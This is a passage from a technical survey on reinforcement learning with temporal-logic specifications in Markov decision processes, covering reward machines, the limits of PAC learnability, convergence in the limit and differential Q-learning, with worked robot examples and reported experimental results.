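The robot that loses reward on its visits shows the difference between requiring an average above a threshold and requiring one at least equal to it. A finite-memory policy can exceed any threshold below 1, but an average of at least 1 requires infinite memory. Before Chatterjee and Doyen's result, the best known algorithm for combining a parity condition with an average needed polynomial space and could take exponential time.

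"Never b" is easier because deletion leaves exactly the policies that satisfy it, so we can maximise J among them in the usual way. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues extend this to MDPs in which no policy is certain to stay safe. They first maximise the probability of staying safe, then the expected average reward on safe runs, which requires only two calls to an existing model checker. For "eventually c", deletion also leaves policies that don't satisfy the specification. Every remaining action may be part of some optimal policy, but a policy can combine these actions in a way that loops forever without reaching c.

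The problem also changes if every run has to satisfy the specification, including runs in a set of probability zero. Suppose a robot can rest for reward 0 or work for reward 1. Each step of work sets off an alarm, which a guard clears with probability 1/2. The specification is "if there are infinitely many alarms, the guard clears infinitely many". A robot that always works has P(sat) = 1 and J = 1, but some possible runs violate the specification.

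The robot can satisfy the specification on every run by working in episodes of 11, 12, 13, … steps and resting forever if the guard clears no alarm during an episode. The probability that the robot ever stops working is below 1/2¹⁰, so J is above 0.999. J cannot reach 1, because if the guard never clears an alarm, the robot must stop working for good after some finite history, and that history has positive probability. Křetínský and colleagues prove a similar result and describe policies that check longer and longer episodes in this way.

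Chatterjee and Doyen also consider an energy condition, which requires that a battery never run out. If a battery gains or loses one unit with equal probability at every step, then almost surely its average change is zero but it eventually runs out, whatever its initial charge. As with "never b", an almost-sure policy must meet this condition on every run. Finite memory is enough to satisfy both this condition and a parity condition almost surely, but deciding whether a policy can do so is at least as hard as solving two-player parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

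### A reward with two layers

The methods above require a model of the MDP. Kazemi and colleagues instead construct a single reward that a learning program can maximise. As they did for their machine with resets, they assume a communicating MDP, an absolute liveness specification and a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. The highest P(sat) is then either 0 or 1.

Their reward machine runs the automaton and adds one bit, which divides the product into two layers:

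- In the first layer, the agent receives the original reward. At each step, the machine moves to the second layer with a small probability β.
- In the second layer, the agent receives the original reward plus a negative constant c₁, chosen so that even the best step there pays less than the worst step in the first layer. An accepting transition takes it back to the first layer.
- The agent can also reset the automaton to its initial state, or return to the first layer without an accepting transition. Either reset gives a reward of c₂, a large negative number.

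The agent therefore spends most of its time collecting the original reward, but at random moments it has to find an accepting transition. As before, the resets keep the product communicating.

For the robot with the costly visits, let β = 0.05 and c₁ = −2. The robot waits for 20 steps on average, moves to the second layer, and makes a visit in two steps. Its average original reward is 20/22, or about 0.91. With β = 0.01, the average would be 100/102, or about 0.98.

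The penalty for resets must be large enough that visiting gives a higher average reward than resetting. With β = 0.05, the average reward from the machine is (20 − 4)/22 ≈ 0.73 if the robot makes the visits. If the robot resets the bit instead, the average is (20 + c₂)/21, which is lower only if c₂ is below about −4.7. The general bound in the proof requires c₂ to be below −59 here, and the magnitude of this bound grows in proportion to 1/β.

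Kazemi and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a threshold for β, and for each smaller β a threshold for c₂. When both parameters meet their thresholds, every positional policy that maximises the new reward on the product also maximises P(sat) and has an original average within ε of the best possible. Both thresholds depend on the MDP.

To remove the remaining loss of ε, the paper lets β shrink towards zero over time in the learned policy, which gives a policy with infinite memory. The paper's theorem requires only that β(i), the value at step i, converge to zero, but the values must also have an infinite sum. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1)², the expected number of moves to the second layer in the whole run is below 0.65, so the robot almost surely stops making visits and P(sat) = 0. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1), the robot makes about 13 visits in the first million steps and almost surely never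 stops making them.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the construction on seven problems with 2 to 28 states, whose products had 8 to 896 states. Learning took at most two seconds on each problem, and every learned policy satisfied its specification with probability 1.

| Problem | States | States in the product | Average reward | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| infmem | 2 | 8 | 0.999 | 1 |
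| vessels | 24 | 576 | −0.100 | 0 |
| five grid problems | 16 to 28 | 256 to 896 | −0.001 to 0.004 | 0 |

The results show that the method can work on small problems with parameters tuned by hand, but they include no comparison with another method for the two-level objective. Two of the reported grid averages are above the best possible value, so they must contain some estimation error. The problem "infmem" appears to be the example in which visits reduce the reward. For that example, the listed default of β = 0.05 would give an average of 0.91, not the reported 0.999, which must come from a smaller β or a different way of measuring the average.

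### Adding the two scores with a weight

A simpler idea is to add a bonus w for each visit to the original reward. If the robot visits the checkpoint once every N steps, its average becomes

(N − 2 + w)/N = 1 + (w − 2)/N.

For w < 2, the robot does best if it never makes a visit, so P(sat) = 0. For w > 2, it does best with N = 2, so it constantly goes back and forth and earns none of the original reward. At w = 2, never visiting and every choice of N give the same average. No weight makes rare visits better than both extremes. Similarly, in the 2 × 2 grid of Hahn and colleagues, no ratio between the reward and the penalty led to an almost-sure policy.

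We could add w · P(sat) to J instead, so that the frequency of visits doesn't matter. Any w > 0 then ranks the policies correctly in the example where visits lower the reward, but a higher reward can still outweigh a chance of failure. In the example with three actions, "right" scores 1 + 0.99w and "middle" scores 0.5 + w, so the robot chooses "middle" only if w > 50. If "right" failed with probability one in a million, w would have to exceed 500,000. As with the penalty for the flooded room, no single weight is large enough for every MDP.

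The two-level order needs no such weight, but it puts any gain in P(sat) ahead of any loss of reward. Here it halves the reward to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If that loss is too large, we can instead maximise J subject to a minimum P(sat) of, say, 0.99999. This allows "right" if its failure probability is one in a million, but not if it is one in a hundred.

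## What can be learned from samples

A learning program doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate them from samples, or observed transitions. A very small error in these estimates can change which policy is best.

### A trap that a million samples can miss

Suppose a robot goes round a loop and falls into a trap with probability p at each step. The specification is "never enter the trap". If p = 0, every run satisfies it. If p > 0, the robot avoids the trap for n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the probability of satisfying the specification is 0.

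If p is one in a million, a million samples miss the trap with probability about 0.37. Ten million samples would almost certainly reveal it, but they would miss a trap with p = one in a hundred million about 90% of the time. P(sat) depends on whether p is zero, and a long series of samples without a fall can show only that p is small.

The limit-average reward J jumps in the same way. If the robot earns 1 for every step that starts outside the trap and 0 for every other step, then J = 1 for p = 0 and J = 0 for every p > 0. Discounted reward does not jump. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it equals

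(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

which for γ = 0.99 falls only from 1 to 0.9999 when p rises from zero to one in a million.

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the MDP is also nearly the best for the true MDP. Discounted reward is robust, but P(sat) and J are not. For example, suppose the robot's loop has an exit. In the true MDP, the loop is safe and the exit always leads into the trap. In the estimate, each of these probabilities is wrong by one in a million, so the robot can fall from the loop into the trap, and the exit has a tiny chance of leading to a safe room. P(sat) in the estimate is therefore zero for staying and one in a million for leaving at once, so the best policy is to leave. In the true MDP, this policy always fails, although staying would always succeed.

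This difference also limits conversions from specifications to discounted reward. A conversion may change the MDP, as the absorbing-state construction does, provided that a program can simulate the new MDP without knowing the original probabilities. Ideally, every policy close enough to optimal in the new problem would be nearly optimal in the original one. Alur and colleagues prove that no conversion achieves this for "never enter the trap" if each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original. With such a conversion, a tiny error in the original probabilities would cause only a tiny error in the new ones, so the policy that leaves the loop would be nearly optimal for discounted reward in the true MDP. It would then have to be nearly optimal for the specification, but it is not. They left open whether a conversion could work if one new step may use any number of original steps.

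### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual standard for learning from a finite number of samples is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples N can depend on ε, δ, the objective, and the numbers of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because they aren't part of the algorithm's input and so can't be used to compute when to stop.

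PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for "never b" or "eventually c", even if the algorithm can keep revising its policy and only has to limit how often the policy is bad. Since a reward machine for "never b" can make J equal to P(sat), no PAC algorithm exists for limit-average reward either.

At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out exactly which LTL formulas have a PAC algorithm. Their argument uses two MDPs with the same three states. The agent starts in g, and its objective is to reach h, which is impossible from q. In the first MDP, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped.

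Always choosing the correct action gives P(sat) = 1, and always choosing the wrong one gives P(sat) = 0. The two MDPs look the same until the agent leaves g, and any choice that helps in one hurts in the other, so any policy's values of P(sat) in the two MDPs add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of optimal in both.

A program that has never seen the agent leave g cannot tell the MDPs apart. In that case, its policy is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of them. The program sees no departure in N samples with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so a failure probability of at most δ requires (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, or

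N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| p | Samples needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| one in a million | 1.6 million |
| one in a billion | 1.6 billion |

For any N fixed in advance, there is a p for which N is too small. This is true even if the program can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

### Which formulas remain learnable

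Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm exactly when it is finitary, which means that the first H letters of a word always determine whether the word satisfies the formula, for some fixed H. "No fall in the first 100 steps" is finitary. None of the four basic patterns is, and we can turn the two MDPs into a counterexample for each of them by choosing suitable labels:

| Specification | Label of g | Label of h | Label of q |
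| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never b | a | a | b |
| eventually c | a | c | a |
| infinitely often c | c | c | a |
| eventually always a | a | a | c |

In every row, a run that reaches h satisfies the specification and a run that reaches q violates it. The general proof constructs such labels for any formula that is not finitary. It uses a word that ends by repeating some block forever. After any number of repetitions, a different continuation would change the truth value of the formula. The state g, or a cycle of states in its place, is labelled with the repeated block. One of the two exits continues the repetition, and the other leads to the different continuation.

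Finitary formulas are learnable because very rare events hardly affect the probability of satisfying them. If p is one in a million, the robot has a 0.9999 probability of getting through its first 100 steps without a fall, so a program that never encounters the trap makes an error of 0.0001. In general, we can express a finitary formula as a reward over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms exist for maximizing such rewards.

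Yang and colleagues also measured how existing methods depend on p, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues. In one test, they ran each method on the two MDPs above, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and with 10 to 100,000 samples, and estimated the probability that it learned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. For the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The other methods gave similar results. The paper describes the required number of samples as growing exponentially. Since p shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also fit this description.

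### What extra knowledge can achieve

The impossibility results assume that the program has no information about the transition probabilities. Suppose we know that every non-zero probability is at least 0.01. If an action has a particular transition, the chance of not seeing it in 459 tries is below 1%. If the minimum were one in a million, the same confidence would take about 4.6 million tries. The program can therefore find the support with any desired confidence by trying every action in every state often enough, and the deletion algorithm then finds an almost-sure policy if one exists. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee that uses such a minimum probability.

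If we know the support, we can find an almost-sure policy without any samples. But when no policy is certain to succeed, knowing the support is not enough for a PAC guarantee. Suppose each action in g can now lead to either h or q. Each action leaves g with probability p, but one leads to h in 90% of departures and the other in 10%. Swapping the actions doesn't change the support, so we can't tell from the support which action is more likely to lead to h, and observing even one departure still takes about 1/p samples.

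An algorithm by Fu and Topcu gives a PAC guarantee for LTL. Alur and colleagues list it among methods that assume the support is known. Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state. In the example, this time is about 1/p, so knowing a bound on it would provide the missing information.

Kazemi and colleagues mention a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar, Salamati and others that identifies the structure of the MDP from data with a certain confidence. To reach that confidence with a number of samples fixed in advance, we again need a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

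Another option is to report how good the policy is known to be. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ashok and others that runs for a given time and returns a policy and a value of ε, which is uninformative when it equals 1, as it can.

### Objectives that look only finitely far ahead

We can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for an objective to be PAC-learnable. An objective, which assigns a score to each run, is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC algorithm, because the algorithm can ignore everything after step H and solve the H-step problem.

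Discounted reward meets this condition. With γ = 0.99, all steps after the first 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight. The score for "never enter the trap" does not meet it, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one enters the trap and scores 0, while the other never enters it and scores 1.

The 2023 paper applies its result to reward machines with discounted reward and to the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues with fixed discount factors. In the earlier paper, Yang and colleagues conjectured that all such relaxed versions of LTL are PAC-learnable if their parameters stay fixed. The conjecture fails for the absorbing-state reward of Hahn and colleagues if the other steps are not discounted. For the specification "infinitely often h", the J of this reward is 1 for the right action in g and 0 for the wrong one for every ζ, so the argument with two MDPs applies unchanged.

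A PAC guarantee for a relaxed objective implies nothing about P(sat) unless the parameters suit the MDP. With γ = 0.99, a program can correctly report that staying in the leaky loop earns 99.99% of the highest possible discounted reward, even though a robot that stays there will almost surely fall into the trap.

### Learning in the limit

A learning algorithm with no guarantee after finitely many samples may still converge in the limit, meaning that the values of its successive policies almost surely converge to the best possible value. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm does this for all LTL formulas.

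*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that, by Theorem 16, converges to optimal policies for limit-average reward in every finite MDP with unknown probabilities. The algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, with discount factors that rise to 1 and errors that fall to 0. The paper presents its convergence proof as the first for average reward that makes no assumptions about the Markov chains that policies produce. Avoiding such assumptions matters because a product with a reward machine often has several recurrent classes with different average rewards, such as the sink and the accepting classes. Theorem 18 combines this result with the paper's reward machines to show that a program can learn optimal policies for every omega-regular specification in the limit.

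Such a sequence works because the product has only finitely many positional policies. Let Δ be the gap between the highest J among them and the next highest. As γ approaches 1, the discounted reward of each policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its J. Once all these values are within Δ/4 of their limits, the value of any policy with the highest J exceeds that of any policy with a lower J by at least Δ/2. If the program then returns a positional policy with an error below Δ/2, that policy maximises J.

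In each round, the program solves a discounted problem only with high probability, so some rounds may fail. If the failure probability in round k is at most 1/k², the sum over all rounds is finite, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. Once the last failure has passed, γ is high enough and the error is small enough, every policy the program returns is optimal.

For example, suppose the robot must choose between a loop that leaks into the trap with probability p per step and a gamble that leads to a safe room or the trap with probability 1/2 each. It earns 1 per step until it enters the trap. The gamble has P(sat) = 1/2 and the loop has P(sat) = 0, but the gamble has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ > 1/(1 + p). If 1 − γ starts at 1/2 and halves in every round, this holds from round 20 on when p is one in a million, but only from round 30 on when p is one in a billion.

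A program cannot determine whether the change is still to come. Before round 20, the loop looks better in every round, just as it would if it had no leak. The gap Δ and the required discount factor both depend on the unknown probabilities, and the program cannot determine whether it has already had its last failed round. Nor can it always stop after a fixed number of samples with a guarantee on its policy, because it would then be a PAC algorithm, and none can exist for this problem.

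### Learning in one unbroken run

The algorithms above can return the system to its initial state whenever necessary. This may not be possible in a factory or for a robot in the field, and a program that must learn in a single run cannot recover if the robot gets permanently trapped. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume a communicating MDP, in which the robot can always return to any state it has left. They published their method in 2022 and extended it in a journal article in 2026.

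This assumption also makes wrong guesses less harmful, whereas in the examples with g, h and q a single wrong move could be irreversible. Suppose the specification is "eventually always a" and the robot can choose between two loops labelled a. One of them occasionally leads into an unlabelled corridor, from which the robot can return, but the robot doesn't know which loop does this. It can start in either loop and switch permanently to the other if it ever enters the corridor. This policy satisfies the specification with probability one whichever loop leads to the corridor, and it needs no samples beforehand.

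The product may still not be communicating, which is why Kazemi and colleagues add the automaton resets described above. A reset doesn't require moving the robot, because the automaton's state exists only in the program's memory.

Resets are safe only for absolute liveness specifications, which still hold when any finite prefix is added to a word that satisfies them. "Eventually c", "infinitely often c" and "eventually always a" have this property, but "never b" does not. If two specifications have it, so does their disjunction, and so does their conjunction unless no word satisfies both. We can check the property for a deterministic Büchi automaton by testing whether it accepts, from every reachable state, every word that it accepts from its initial state.

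Replacing any satisfiable specification φ with F φ, "eventually φ", gives an absolute liveness specification. Kazemi and colleagues use this to argue that the class is broad, but the replacement can change the task considerably. "Never b" becomes "eventually never b", which allows the robot to flood any finite number of times. The car that had to visit the petrol station exactly once must now visit it at least once but only finitely often.

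The 2026 article also covers weakly communicating MDPs, which can contain states that the run eventually leaves for good under every policy. The specification must then be a fairness specification, whose truth doesn't change if we add or delete a finite beginning of the run. "Infinitely often c" qualifies, but "eventually c" does not, because the only c might be in a state that the robot can never visit again.

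### Differential Q-learning

Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning, which has no discount factor, to maximise the average reward in the product. The algorithm keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward per step and, for each state s and action a, an estimate Q(s, a) of how much better or worse than average it is to start in s by taking a.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′. The algorithm computes the error

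e = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then adds α·e to Q(s, a) and η·α·e to r̄, where α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. For example, if r̄ = 0.1, all Q-values are zero and r = 1, then e = 0.9. With α = η = 0.1, Q(s, a) rises to 0.09 and r̄ to 0.109. Rewards above the current average thus raise both estimates, and rewards below it lower them, unless the difference in Q-values compensates.

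According to Kazemi and colleagues, r̄ converges to the best average reward if the MDP is communicating and the learning rate decreases at a suitable pace. The agent must also update every state-action pair infinitely often, and no pair may get too small a share of the updates. Finally, the equations for the best Q-values must have only one solution, apart from those obtained by adding the same constant to every Q-value.

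The last condition can fail in the product with resets. For example, if the specification is "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the robot may be able to stay either in a room labelled a or in a room without the label. Both choices earn 1 per step, and switching between them requires a reset. The equations require only that neither room be better than the other by more than the reward lost by switching, so they have many solutions. Kazemi and colleagues also cite later work on learning from a single run in weakly communicating MDPs, which include all communicating ones.

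If the algorithm converges and the reset penalty is large enough for the MDP, the learned policy maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. Solving a sequence of discounted problems avoids having to set a parameter large enough for the MDP, but requires learning in episodes.

### Experiments with and without resets to the start

Kazemi et al. compared their method with those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on communicating MDPs. In the first experiment, no method could reset the robot to its starting place. For each method and problem, they drew 200 random combinations of parameters and trained for 10 million steps with each. They had chosen the parameter ranges so that the earlier methods could succeed when episodes were allowed.

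On many of the problems, no combination of parameters succeeded for either of the two earlier methods, and every policy they learned had P(sat) = 0. The new method reached P(sat) = 1 with at least one combination on every problem. It did not succeed with every combination, so the choice of parameters still mattered.

In the second experiment, the earlier methods could use episodes, while the new method still learned in one run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand to minimise training time and used a model checker to verify that the learned policies were optimal. The times below are in seconds, averaged over five runs.

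| Problem | States in the product | New method | Faster earlier method | Slower earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 9.88 | 20.23 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.09 | 3.45 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 2.33 | 3.94 |

Of the ten problems, the new method was fastest on three and slowest on three, including the two with the largest products. The experiments therefore show no general advantage for average reward when episodes are available, but the new method has the advantage of also working without them.

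The reset penalty was 1 on eight of the ten problems and 2 on "doublegrid", but 150 on "adverse". Kazemi and colleagues could tune the penalty by hand by checking each learned policy with a model checker, which requires the transition probabilities.
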